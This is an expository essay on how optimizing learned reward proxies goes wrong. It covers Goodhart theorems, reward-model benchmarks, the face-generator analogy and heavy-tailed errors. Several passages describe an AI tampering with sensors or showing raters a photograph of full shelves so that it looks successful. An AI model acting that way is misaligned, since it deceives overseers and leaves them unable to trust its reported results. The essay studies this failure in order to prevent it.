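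Collecting different data may not help. Suppose there are a thousand bad policies and no two of them ever do the same thing. However the developers distribute their data, the behavior of at least one of these policies will make up a thousandth of it or less. If the permitted average error is large enough to allow a large error on that small a share of the data, no data distribution is safe.

Developers usually penalize the system for moving too far from the model they started with. Fluri and colleagues show that with this penalty, under some further conditions, a low enough average error is still safe and a fixed one still leaves some data unsafe. They prove a separate version for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on people's comparisons between answers. In that setting, the data are unsafe if, for every prompt, the original model has some bad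 answer that it gives rarely enough. This condition seems likely to hold for language models, which spread a tiny share of their probability over an enormous number of possible answers.

These theorems are worst-case results. A single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, even if training would never produce that model. In a summary of the work, Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how far these failures explain the ones people see in practice. Fluri calls the results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use, which seems about right. The theorems do show that a low test error can't establish safety without a further assumption about what training tends to produce.

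### Catastrophic proxies that pass a strict test

Cross and colleagues ask a similar question about an AI that optimizes the whole world. They describe an optimizer by how it changes the probabilities of outcomes. When its power k is zero, the probabilities don't change. As k increases, the expected proxy score never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability goes to outcomes that score close to the maximum. One such optimizer multiplies the starting probability of each outcome x by e^(kV(x)) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

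In the railway example, the AI gives its highest score to a crash. If all four switch settings start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% at k = 0, 70% at k = 10 and 99% at k = 50. The expected value for people falls from 0.5 to 0.26 and then to 0.006.

Cross and colleagues call a proxy *catastrophic* if every optimizer of this kind, from every starting distribution, drives the expected true value to the lowest possible level in the limit. The railway proxy is catastrophic in this sense. The test must become much stricter as the system controls more. Twenty switches have about a million settings, and a single error among them can cause a catastrophe if people consider none of the settings perfect.

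The result changes if people give some states the maximum score of 1 and their values take at least three levels. A catastrophic proxy then has to be wrong about every one of these perfect states as well as one of the worst. With 10,000 perfect states among a million, that means at least 10,001 errors. This is only partly reassuring, because it depends on the strict definition of "catastrophic". A proxy that is wrong only about one terrible state can give it a score of 1, the same as the perfect states. That proxy isn't catastrophic, because some optimizers would settle on a perfect state, but others would settle on the terrible one.

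Their result for continuous worlds is stronger. A state is now a point in a cube with any number of dimensions, and both value functions are continuous and range from 0 to 1. The test limits how often the proxy can be off by more than some tolerance on states sampled from a probability density. However small the tolerance and the permitted frequency are, and whatever people value, some catastrophic proxy passes the test.

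The proof adds a thin spike to the proxy at the worst state. Suppose the state is a number x from 0 to 1 and the true value is U = x, so the worst state is x = 0. Let the proxy fall steeply from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 0.001, then rise steadily to 0.99 at x = 1. Outside the spike, the proxy is within 0.01 of U. If the test samples x uniformly, about one sample in a thousand falls in the spike, and the average error is about 0.006. But the proxy is highest at x = 0, so a maximizer picks the worst state.

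In this one-dimensional world, the spike has to be narrow to have little effect on the average error. With more dimensions, it can be wider. In ten dimensions, for example, a region a tenth as wide as the world in every direction takes up one ten-billionth of the space.

Cross and colleagues call the proxy in their proof "not particularly natural", and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They don't estimate how likely training is to produce a catastrophic proxy, which would require a probability distribution over the functions that training might learn. There is evidence that networks favour simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and changing the language can make the probability of a given function as high or low as you like.

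A limit on the largest gap would exclude the spike, just as it excluded the railway proxy. Such a limit is hard to enforce, because changing the proxy in one tiny region can raise the largest gap from 0.01 to 1.

### When the data reward the appearance of success

In their reply to Grace, Jenner and Treutlein give a less contrived example than spikes and emoji answers. An AI tampers with all the sensors that people rely on, so people believe things are going well when they aren't. A reward model trained on human ratings might be nearly right in ordinary situations and still give sensor tampering a high score. Jenner and Treutlein expect training to produce errors like this, where the reward model scores what people believe about the world instead of its actual state.

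The main cause of this error is mistaken ratings, not rarity. Suppose people rate a warehouse system by looking at a camera feed. In 999 of 1,000 recorded cases the feed is accurate, and in the other a photograph of full shelves hides empty ones. The raters are fooled, so they give that case a high rating too. A proxy that predicts all 1,000 ratings perfectly has no measured error, but it scores the photograph as highly as full shelves. If the photograph is easier to arrange, the system has no reason to stock anything. Adding more cases with photographs wouldn't correct the error, because people would rate those highly as well.

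This is why Jenner and Treutlein don't think a shortage of examples is the hardest part of the problem. They think even a perfect prediction of what people would say about any pair of outcomes would be unsafe to optimize, because training would still favour what looks good to people over what they would endorse if they knew more and had longer to think.

The argument is strong against relying on more ratings of the same kind, but weaker as a prediction of which goal a trained system will learn. If the records contain no tampering, "keep the shelves full" and "keep the picture full" fit them equally well, and the data don't determine which one a network learns. Jenner and Treutlein themselves acknowledge that a trained system probably won't end up optimizing the reward signal, so things might turn out fine. People can also improve the ratings, for example by occasionally walking into the warehouse,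 although a capable enough system might find a way to fool them there too.

### Can smoothness rule out hidden errors?

The best answer to the thin spike example is that values don't normally change so abruptly. There, the proxy drops from 1 to 0 while the state moves by only a thousandth. If both functions change gradually, a proxy that is right at one point can't be far wrong nearby.

If U and V are limited in how fast they can change, agreement at sample points also limits the error nearby. Suppose neither changes by more than L per unit of distance, and the two agree at a set of sample points. Let x be an outcome within a distance r of a sample point s. Then V(x) ≤ V(s) + Lr = U(s) + Lr ≤ U(x) + 2Lr, and swapping U and V gives the limit in the other direction. If every outcome is within r of a sample point, the uniform error is at most 2Lr and regret is at most 4Lr.

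If L = 1 and the outcome is one number between 0 and 1, ten sample points spaced 0.1 apart put every outcome within 0.05 of a sample. The uniform error is therefore at most 0.1, even between samples.

The number of points needed grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. If ten numbers describe the outcome, and distance means the largest difference in any one of them, the same spacing takes 10¹⁰ points. A million people who each rated a hundred outcomes a day could rate them all in a hundred days. With twenty numbers, there would be 10²⁰ points, and rating them at the same pace would take nearly three billion years.

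Smoothness also limits how large the biggest error can be for a given average error, but this limit, too, weakens as the number of dimensions grows. With L = 1 and data spread evenly, an average error of one millionth limits the largest gap to 0.002 in one dimension, but allows a gap of 0.67 in ten. The gap has to shrink gradually away from its peak, but in ten dimensions the region it covers is such a small part of the space that it barely affects the average.

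A neural network's largest error can be far greater than its average error, even when it is learning a function of one variable. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender trained a network on 1,000 samples of a smooth, wavy curve (*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, 2022). The network's average error was 0.0028 and its largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much.

They also prove that this is hard to avoid in general. Suppose we know only that some neural network of a given size and common type computes the target. The number of samples needed to guarantee a small error everywhere then grows exponentially with the number of inputs, whatever the learning method, even if the learner chooses each sample based on the previous ones. In one of their examples, with 15 inputs and seven layers, that number exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The number needed to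 guarantee a small average squared error grows only polynomially.

But that theorem covers the hardest target in a large class, and Berner and colleagues point out that knowing more about the target can make the problem easy. For example, m samples determine any one-variable polynomial of degree less than m. Someone who thinks human values are learnable can reply that these values have structure. If the worth of an outcome depended smoothly on only three features, and the learner knew which three, a spacing of 0.1 would take 1,000 points rather than 10¹⁰. But the true objective may also have thresholds, such as the height at which the flood wall keeps the town dry, and smoothness doesn't help near them.

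Nobody can sample outcomes densely enough for the guarantee to apply to anything as complicated as the future of the world, so the case for continuity depends on how well learning generalizes, which people can measure.

### Reward models outside their training data

In recent measurements, reward models often perform adequately on new material when the task stays the same, but do much worse when the task changes.

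*SoliReward* (2025) describes a reward model that judges whether generated videos contain distortions or break the laws of physics. The model was right on 78.5% of held-out examples from its own dataset and 80.1% of examples from elsewhere. This is good evidence for Grace's side, since the model was no less accurate on unfamiliar material.

*Rewarding DINO* (2026) tests a reward model for robots in both situations. The model's accuracy at picking the better of two moments fell by only 0.002 on instructions with new wording. But when the researchers trained it on opening a drawer and tested it on closing one, its accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51, about the same as guessing. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports a similar difference for a model that predicts whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will succeed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the model scored about 0.86 for agents it had trained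 on and 0.835 for a new agent attempting the same tasks. But on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, it did no better than an untrained version.

A reward model can misjudge even a familiar task if it has learned to rely on the wrong feature. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed that in a popular test of reward models, every correct maths solution had its final answer in a box and every incorrect one had it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, a leading model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Other changes that should have made no difference, such as extra punctuation or typing errors, also lowered accuracy, in some cases to below chance.

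Wu and colleagues trained a model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text. On difficult chat questions, this cut the average drop in accuracy from 16.6 points to 8.7. The training also helped against changes that weren't paraphrases, so the model seems to have learned something more general than how to handle paraphrases.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a newer test, built mostly from previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The drop can't all be due to unfamiliar questions, because the new test was also deliberately harder, with models having to pick the one good answer from four instead of two.

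These results are also averages, over new examples instead of old ones. If a reward model is 80% accurate on unfamiliar videos, we still know little about the video it overrates most. Accuracy also measures only how often a model picks the right answer, so a mistake on a near tie counts the same as a disastrous misjudgement. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the proxy's accuracy among high-value answers is what matters when a language model is trained against it, because a strong optimizer will end up among those answers, and overall error statistics don't measure this.

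Checking every possible outcome is feasible only for tiny problems. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did it for one-token answers with ten reward models. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, then scored every token (a word or a piece of one) in each model's vocabulary as an answer, up to about 256,000 tokens per model. The models overvalued common tokens and gave lower scores to references to some groups of people, and models with similar training often scored the same tokens differently. Checking every two-token answer would take as many as 66 billion scores per model.

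An error in a reward model can also stay hidden because the system trained alongside the model never exploited it. McKinney, Duan and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by reusing learned reward models to train new agents from scratch. In some cases, the new agents failed.

### Looking for errors where the optimizer will go

If the dangerous errors are rare in ordinary data, people can look for them elsewhere. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, tried this with AI judges, which are language models that score the output of other models. They obtained more trustworthy scores for a few outputs, used those scores to correct the judge, and used the corrected judge to train a model. They varied which outputs got the more trustworthy scores.

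In one experiment, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with made-up vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. Only 1.6% of the original model's notes contained three or more made-up vital signs. Even after Dandapanthula and colleagues corrected the judge with eight typical notes, training raised the figure to 19.8%. When they instead chose eight notes like those a model optimized against the judge would write, with extra weight on the rarer ones, the figure was 1.0%.

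They found the same pattern with trivia questions where the user had stated a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the judge raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 corrections to typical answers, compared with 2.1% after 256 targeted corrections. Collecting every answer that needed checking took about 450 targeted draws but more than 14,000 ordinary ones. Their theory predicts about this ratio, since ordinary sampling reaches a wrong answer only about once in 32 tries.

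These experiments support both sides. A judge that looked accurate on typical outputs made rare errors, which did real damage once training began to exploit them. But a few well-chosen labels were enough to repair the judge, so using an imperfect proxy didn't make the damage unavoidable. However, the researchers deliberately biased the trivia judge, and in the clinical experiment they used another AI model for the trustworthy scores because they couldn't get doctors to review thousands of notes.

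The method also assumes that the new labels are correct. In the warehouse example, the method would quickly find the outcome with a photograph in front of the camera, because the optimizer is moving toward it. But a person who saw only the camera feed would again give that outcome a high score.

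## What face generation shows about learned values

Correcting a judge in the regions the optimizer will reach repairs errors that training has already made. Grace expects those errors to be small, and her main evidence is how well machine learning has learned to generate faces. She took her examples from the website This Person Does Not Exist, where almost none of the computer-generated portraits were obviously misshapen. She reproduced eight without picking out the good ones, and all of them had noses. She once saw a face made of neon green goo, but guessed that developers could make such failures very rare if they cared to. She thought that if an AI learned her values as well as AI has learned faces, it might plausibly carry them out better than she does.

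Eight portraits can rule out a common fault but not a rare one. If one portrait in a hundred were badly wrong, eight random portraits would all look fine 92% of the time. They also can't show whether the generator leaves out some kind of face entirely, because every portrait it does produce could still be perfect. Such omissions are a known weakness of the kind of generator behind the website.

### Sampling, typicality and search

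A model of faces can produce a picture in several ways, and much of the argument over Grace's analogy is about which of these ways an AI pursuing learned values would resemble.

Suppose each picture in a large collection is described by a single number x between −10 and 10. Half the pictures are faces, and their numbers follow a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other half are not faces, and their numbers follow the same curve centred on −1. The most accurate possible detector puts the odds that a picture is a face at e⁸ˣ to 1.

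| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Sample from the distribution of faces | Between 0 and 2 about 95% of the time |
| Take the most typical face | 1 |
| Search for the picture with the highest detector score | 10 |

The search picks x = 10, which is 18 standard deviations from the average face, even though no detector could sort the collection more accurately. The detector is already 99.97% confident at x = 1, and its confidence keeps rising as x moves further from the non-faces. That confidence is justified for pictures from the collection, where x = 10 practically never occurs, but not for a picture found by searching for a high score.

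A detector can learn enough to separate faces from other pictures without learning enough to draw one, because drawing a face requires learning where faces lie among all possible pictures, not just a boundary that separates them from the rest.

### How the generators work

This Person Does Not Exist uses a *generative adversarial network*, which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives real photographs and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between making the discriminator better at telling the two kinds of image apart and making the generator better at producing images that the discriminator rates as real.

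Let p(x) be how often an image occurs among the photographs and g(x) how often the generator produces it. The best possible discriminator scores the image p(x)/(p(x) + g(x)). Suppose noseless faces make up 1% of the generator's output but only 0.001% of the photographs. The discriminator can learn to score them at about 0.1%, and the generator raises its scores by drawing noses. If an ordinary type of face makes up 2% of the photographs but 1% of the output, it scores 67%, so the generator gains by producing more of them. In the ideal case, the process ends when the two frequencies match and every image scores 50%.

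This explains why generators don't leave out noses, since an omission that the discriminator can detect raises the generator's loss every time. The discriminator's score reflects how often an image appears among real images relative to generated ones, not how facelike it is. Training therefore hardly constrains the score for an image that appears in neither set.

To build a *diffusion model*, by contrast, developers add random noise to photographs, from a faint speckle up to pure static, and train a network to estimate the original photographs. To make a new image, the model starts from static and removes a little noise at a time.

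The one-number faces show how this differs from a search. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 5 has changed a face's number to 10. Real faces lie close to 1, so the best estimate of the original is 1 + (0.25/25.25) × 9, or about 1.09. The denoiser therefore moves 10 almost all the way back to an ordinary face, even though the detector gives 10 the highest score available.

Both kinds of generator therefore sample images and do not search for an extreme one. More computing power, in training or in generation, brings their output closer to real photographs.

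### Soares's question

In a 2022 Twitter reply to Grace, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, said to wake him "when the allegedly maximally facelike image looks human". He meant that good-looking samples prove little, because a powerful AI would push its learned values to their maximum.

One reader thought the question was confused. The natural way to get the most facelike image from a generator is to give it the most probable input, with all the random numbers set to zero. The reader did this with a version of StyleGAN, the type of network behind the website, and got a normal face.

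That result answers a different question from the one Soares asked. Another reader pointed out that someone who wants a very good essay has no use for the most probable one, which would be a single word (or, adjusting for length, the same word over and over). People want a learned value function for choosing between outcomes, so it has to stay accurate when a system searches for the highest-scoring outcome. A model that samples faces corresponds to one that samples ordinary states of the world, which people don't need an AI to produce.

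The most probable item can be unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, though this happens less than once in 10²² attempts. A face made from all-zero inputs happens to look ordinary, but probability doesn't guarantee this.

A defender of Grace's analogy replied that face generators don't have Soares's problem at any scale, because they never maximize facelikeness. The defender said that freezing the discriminator and searching for the image it scores highest would probably produce something horrifying, but that people don't use the models that way. Ege Erdil answered that people avoid doing this because they know it fails, and that the example was meant to show this failure.

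Both are right about the operation they have in mind. Generators show that machine learning can capture something as complicated as a face without dropping an essential part, as Grace argued. They are poor evidence about a system that picks whichever plan scores highest on a learned function, because they don't choose their outputs that way. Another reader who defended the analogy accepted that detectors that withstand attack are very hard to build, but doubted that an AI's values would need to withstand an arbitrarily capable adversary for things to go well. Whether the values need to be that robust depends on how hard the system searches.

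### What maximizing a detector produces

People had run Soares's test on image classifiers well before 2022. DeepDream, a program that Google engineers released in 2015, alters a picture to strengthen whatever a trained network already detects in it, and it became known for filling skies with eyes and dogs' heads. When people instead searched for an image without starting from a picture, they often got static or abstract patterns that the classifier labeled with near certainty. Adding noise too faint for a person to notice could also make a classifier label a dog as an elephant.

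Erdil described the same problem in protein design. The naive method is to train a network to predict some property of a protein from its structure, freeze the network, and search for the structure with the highest prediction. The search returns garbage because the goal is a protein that doesn't exist yet, so the search has to leave the region where the network's predictions are reliable.

Biological face detectors have a similar weakness. Neuroscientists recorded from neurons that respond strongly to faces, repeatedly adjusting the images they showed to increase the response. This produced images that excited the neurons about as much as faces do, but that people judged to be unlike real faces. This suggests that the weakness isn't limited to the artificial networks of the 2010s, although a few neurons are a much cruder detector than a whole person.

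Some evidence supports the continuity argument. When developers train a classifier on images deliberately altered to fool it, maximizing its score for a class tends to produce a recognisable picture. The picture may still be odd, but it is far from static. So the answer to Soares depends partly on how developers train the detector, and they can improve that training.

In an adversarial network, the discriminator keeps training alongside the generator, so it learns to catch each flaw the generator finds. Erdil noted that if the discriminator stays fixed while the generator keeps learning, the generator eventually exploits some defect and produces images that look obviously wrong to a person. Another reader compared this to reinforcement learning, where many systems pair an *actor*, which chooses actions, with a *critic*, which estimates how well they will turn out. The critic stays accurate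 only while it receives new information about results. Once that stops, the actor can find actions that the critic overrates.

### Planning by sampling

Grace's defender also gave a more ambitious reply, that an AI could plan the way a diffusion model generates images. It would learn the distribution of realistic plans and their consequences, then sample from the plans that lead to good outcomes instead of searching for the one with the highest score. The plans would stay realistic for the same reason the generated faces do.

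Suppose that 10% of the plans a system might generate are good, 0.1% only look good, and the rest are visibly poor. A judge approves every plan that looks good, but scores the bad ones among them slightly higher than the good ones. A system that maximizes the judge's score will always pick a bad plan. A system that samples at random from the plans the same judge approves will pick a bad one only about 1% of the time (0.1 out of 10.1).

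This advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. If only 0.01% of plans succeed and 0.1% merely look successful, 91% of the approved plans are bad. The critic who used the essay example made the same point, that if you ask an AI for something really difficult, fooling you needs to be at least as difficult as doing it.

The defender agreed that this kind of failure was the one to worry about. A grotesque face is like an unrealistic plan, which doesn't work. The dangerous failure is like a flawless image of a corpse when you asked for a happy person, and it arises when the generator has become much more powerful than the judge. The defender proposed to keep improving the two together and to test the system in a simulation before it can affect anything real.

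The defender also suggested that judging plans may turn out to be easier than making them, since networks could recognise objects in images better than people could long before networks could draw convincing images. That is a reasonable guess, but judging a plan requires predicting its consequences as well as deciding whether they would be good, whereas the judge of an image has the whole image available.

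The defender also accepts that giving the judge more influence in this kind of planner produces plans that score higher but are less realistic. The same happens with the one-number faces. If a sampler multiplies each face's probability by a factor proportional to eᵏˣ, the centre of the distribution moves from 1 to 1 + k/4. With k = 4 it moves to 2, at the edge of the normal range, and with k = 16 it moves to 5, where there are no real faces. Developers make a similar change when they tune an image generator to score well on a learned model of people's taste, so the tuned generator optimizes as well as samples. Keeping k small is one of several ways to penalize departures from ordinary behaviour.

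The critic thought this trade-off would be fatal for planning. Faces are easy to generate because they are common in the training data, the critic argued, while most good futures would look strange from the present. As an experiment, the critic proposed training a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces, then using a face detector to steer it towards them. The critic predicted that getting good faces this way would be very fiddly or impossible.

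The defender replied that people plan for strange futures without much difficulty, and that a planner could learn from its own simulated plans, gradually widening the range of plans it treats as realistic. This may well work, but it gives up some of the protection, because each round adds plans that are further from anything people have judged.

Imitating people more strictly would avoid that problem, but it would limit the system to plans that people would think of, and the system would repeat their mistakes. Erdil added that strict imitation isn't entirely safe either, since building a powerful maximizer is something a person might do.

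### Judging faces and judging outcomes

Erdil discussed Grace's post at length with Ronny Fernandez, who thought its treatment of values was the strongest part, while Erdil thought it was the weakest. Erdil said it was no surprise that the portraits had noses, because a misaligned system would also look fine in the situations that people had checked. For Erdil, the test was whether you would connect the face model to an arbitrarily powerful optimizer and let it act without restriction.

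Fernandez said he would trust the model to draw a face even if the whole world depended on it. This seemed reasonable to the two of them because people can tell almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face, so a picture that seems right almost always is right. Both considered it an important difference that people are much worse at telling whether a plan or a state of the world is good, as when the photograph of full shelves fooled the warehouse raters.

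"Almost perfectly" is a slight exaggeration. *Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) studies the human habit of seeing faces in coffee stains and clouds. Someone who sees a face in a cloud usually knows it is a cloud and can look again, but someone who wrongly approves of a plan may not be able to discover the mistake by looking again.

Fernandez suggested training the system to give high scores only to states of the world that people confidently judged to be good, and low scores to those they were unsure or disagreed about. This would exclude many strange proposals, but Erdil objected that the AI could still find proposals that people confidently but mistakenly judged to be good.

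Fernandez concluded that Grace's argument had shifted the difficulty from the complexity of human values, which machine learning can handle, to extracting a system's knowledge about outcomes that people can't see for themselves. Alignment researchers call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. Erdil largely agreed but still thought fragility mattered, because a wrong value function is so harmful when an optimizer pushes it very far before anybody can correct it.

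They also disagreed about how reassuring a low error rate is. Erdil guessed that one or two portraits in a million would look very unrealistic. This doesn't matter with faces, because a bad portrait does no harm and developers can use it to see what to fix. Fernandez, who had been expecting advanced AI to aim for a worthless world about 70% of the time, said he would be pretty happy with one mistake in a million. Erdil replied that the world would run such systems a great many times. If each important decision has an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% over ten thousand decisions and about 63% over a million.

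This arithmetic is pessimistic because it assumes that every mistake is disastrous and that nobody learns from the near misses. Erdil thought most failures would instead leave a civilization with some important value distorted or given the wrong weight, a serious loss but much better than extinction. He rejected Grace's argument even though he was less worried about AI overall than she was.

### Knowing values and acting on them

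Some readers thought the comparison missed the point. As they remembered it, people who worried about AI had always expected a superintelligent system to understand human values, just as it would understand chemistry, but feared that it wouldn't care about those values. Grace's defender disputed this history, saying that when Yudkowsky was writing his early essays, many people doubted that machines could learn anything as complicated as human values before it was too late. If that is right, the success of image models removes this doubt as a reason for pessimism, but not the fear that AI won't care about what we value.

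Image models also illustrate why a system can predict what people value without aiming to promote it. Developers can use a face detector to steer a generator towards faces, or reverse the sign to steer it away from them. The detector is equally accurate in both cases. Similarly, a system that could predict how much people would value each outcome could use its predictions to help them, manipulate them or bargain with them, and more accurate predictions would make it better at any of these.

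A good reply on Grace's behalf is that a face generator knows what faces look like and also draws them, because its training rewarded drawing them. Her argument likewise concerns systems that people train to have humanlike goals, and she predicts that such systems will mostly care about what their trainers wanted them to care about.

But a face generator only produces portraits, so anyone who looks at enough of them has seen the behaviour that matters. For a system that acts over years, several goals may fit everything it did in training, as in the warehouse example. The face analogy can't help us tell which of those goals the system has, because an image generator has no later opportunity to act on a different goal.

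Erdil's example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, shows that knowledge and aims can diverge without any deception. Training rewarded AlphaGo for winning, regardless of the margin. When it is far ahead, it plays careless-looking moves, which frustrates people who want to learn from it how to play a position well. AlphaGo plays Go far better than they do, but its training never rewarded it for finding the move they would call best.

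## How stronger optimization finds the errors

A face detector can sort ordinary pictures almost perfectly and still give its highest score to an image that isn't a face. Whether a system optimizing a proxy finds such an error depends on how hard it searches and how often the proxy is very wrong.

### Keeping the best of n

Suppose a system draws n outcomes at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means stronger optimization. The draws come from a *base distribution*, the spread of outcomes that would occur without any optimization. Each outcome's proxy score V is its true value U plus an error X independent of U. Let U and X both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

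The draw with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 then has an expected true value of about 2.3, compared with 3.2 if the system chose by true value directly. The proxy score V has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.24 × √2 = 4.58. True value and error contribute equally to that score on average, so the true value is half of it, 2.29. For any number of draws n, the system gets 71% of the true value that a perfect proxy would give it, so stronger optimization always raises the expected true value despite the loss from error.

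Suppose a proxy is exactly right about 999 outcomes in 1,000 and hugely overrates the other one. The errors vary so much in size that if the system draws several overrated outcomes, it picks the one with the largest error, whatever its true value. So the system picks the best of the n outcomes if none is overrated, and otherwise picks one that is no better, on average, than a random outcome.

| Outcomes drawn (n) | Perfect proxy | Normal errors | Rare, extreme errors |
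|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 10 or 100 draws, the proxy with rare errors does better than the one with normal errors. With 10,000 draws, the proxy with rare errors does no better than picking at random, although the proxy hasn't changed. Someone who compared the two at 100 draws would choose the wrong one for a stronger system.

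True value doesn't recover from these errors as n grows, because there is always a larger error to find. If the proxy instead overrated the same outcomes by exactly 100 points each, true value would drop to about 1.4 at n = 1,000, then recover to 1.5 at 10,000 and 2.5 at 100,000. By then the system would have many equally overrated outcomes to choose from, and it would pick the best of those.

### Light and heavy tails

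The *tail* of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. A tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding a level t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa explain why this matters by looking at the most likely way for an outcome to get a high proxy score.

If true value and error are both standard normal, a proxy score of 8 is about nine million times as likely to come from an even split of 4 and 4 as from a true value of 0 and an error of 8, because one extreme value is much rarer than two moderate ones. But if the true value is still normal and the probability density of large errors falls off only as 1/x⁴, a true value of 0 with an error of 8 is 186 times as likely as the even split. At a proxy score of 16, a true value of 0 with an error of 16 is about five trillion times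 as likely as an even split.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) turn this into theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. One of their models of optimization accepts only outcomes with a proxy score of at least t, and then raises t. The expected true value of an accepted outcome falls back to that of a random pick under these conditions:

- U and X are independent, and U has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*. This means that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed a high level as a single error is, because a very large sum nearly always comes from one extreme error. Power laws and log-normal distributions have this property.
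- U has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p above 1, tᵖ · P(U > t)/P(X > t) shrinks to zero as t grows.

They also prove that expected true value grows without limit as optimization gets stronger, provided that true value U and error X are independent, U has a finite mean but no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) shrinks to zero as t grows. Normal errors meet this last condition. A normal error at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above it.

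If the error is heavy-tailed but true value has an even heavier tail, the unfavourable theorem applies with the two swapped. Strong selection then produces high true value, with no more error than a random pick would have. This might describe choosing among research projects, if a few are worth far more than the rest and nobody overrates a project by nearly that much.

### When further selection does harm

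El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They ask whether proxy score and true value are still positively correlated among the outcomes with the highest proxy scores. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if this correlation falls to zero and *strong* if it becomes negative.

| True value | Error | Result of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
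| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | True value rises, then levels off |
| Normal | Normal | True value keeps rising, though the correlation slowly falls to zero |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | True value rises, then falls back to that of a random pick |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The proxy stays an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | The correlation eventually becomes negative |

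In the exponential case, true value levels off at 0.90 when the average error is 0.1. With normal errors, the correlation falls extremely slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the true value's, the correlation remains substantial until the system selects about one outcome in 5 × 10²¹.

The negative correlation comes from a property of power laws. If the density of large errors falls as 1/x⁴, errors above any high level average 1.5 times that level. Suppose we select outcomes with proxy scores above 10. An outcome with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, so its error and its score both average 15. An outcome with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 9, so its error averages 13.5 and its score averages 14.5. Among outcomes with high proxy scores, the worse ones therefore score higher on average.

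El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate roughly how strictly one can safely select on a proxy when true value is bounded and the proxy's errors follow a power law. If the proxy's overall correlation with true value is 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14% may be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If true value also has a heavy tail, selection can be much stricter before it does harm. In one of their calculations, where the error's standard deviation was 1/256 of the true value's, selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million.

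El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system for a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have recently seen. The measure used to choose between versions of the system underestimated this drift, but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true objective. The best of 100,000 versions had a true score of 56,539, while the version with the highest measured score had a true score of 986. They don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real recommender systems, but it shows how a feedback loop can produce very large errors from one mistaken number.

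### When the errors depend on the outcome

Nearly all of these results assume that the error is independent of true value. The technical sequel, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proves that under this assumption selection never does worse than a random pick. For any given error, requiring a high total score can only favour higher true values. Most of the failures that worry people are worse than a random pick, so they must involve some dependence between error and true value.

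A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* thought this assumption implausible for most applications. A smile on a human-looking face is usually a sign of a happy person, but if lifelike models of people far outnumbered actual people, smiles would be no evidence of happiness. The proxy would no longer track the true value, so its error wouldn't be random noise added to that value.

The favourable theorem's conclusion can also fail when the error depends on true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exactly right about outcomes worth less than −1 or more than 1. For outcomes in between, its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. But as selection gets stronger, nearly all the highest scores belong to outcomes worth between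 −1 and 1, so expected true value can't rise above 1 in the limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case. Errors again average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but their tails are slightly heavier for worse outcomes. Expected true value then falls without limit as optimization gets stronger.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) work out two ways a proxy's error can depend on true value. If true value and error are jointly normal, expected true value is a straight-line function of the proxy score, so a proxy that correlates positively with true value stays useful however strong the selection. In their other case, the largest errors tend to occur on the worst outcomes, and expected true value falls towards its minimum as the proxy score rises. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. At a proxy score of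 10, expected true value is about 0.01 if the density of errors falls as 1/x³, and about 0.0001 if it falls as 1/x⁵. So a light tail is reassuring only if we also know something about which outcomes the proxy overrates.

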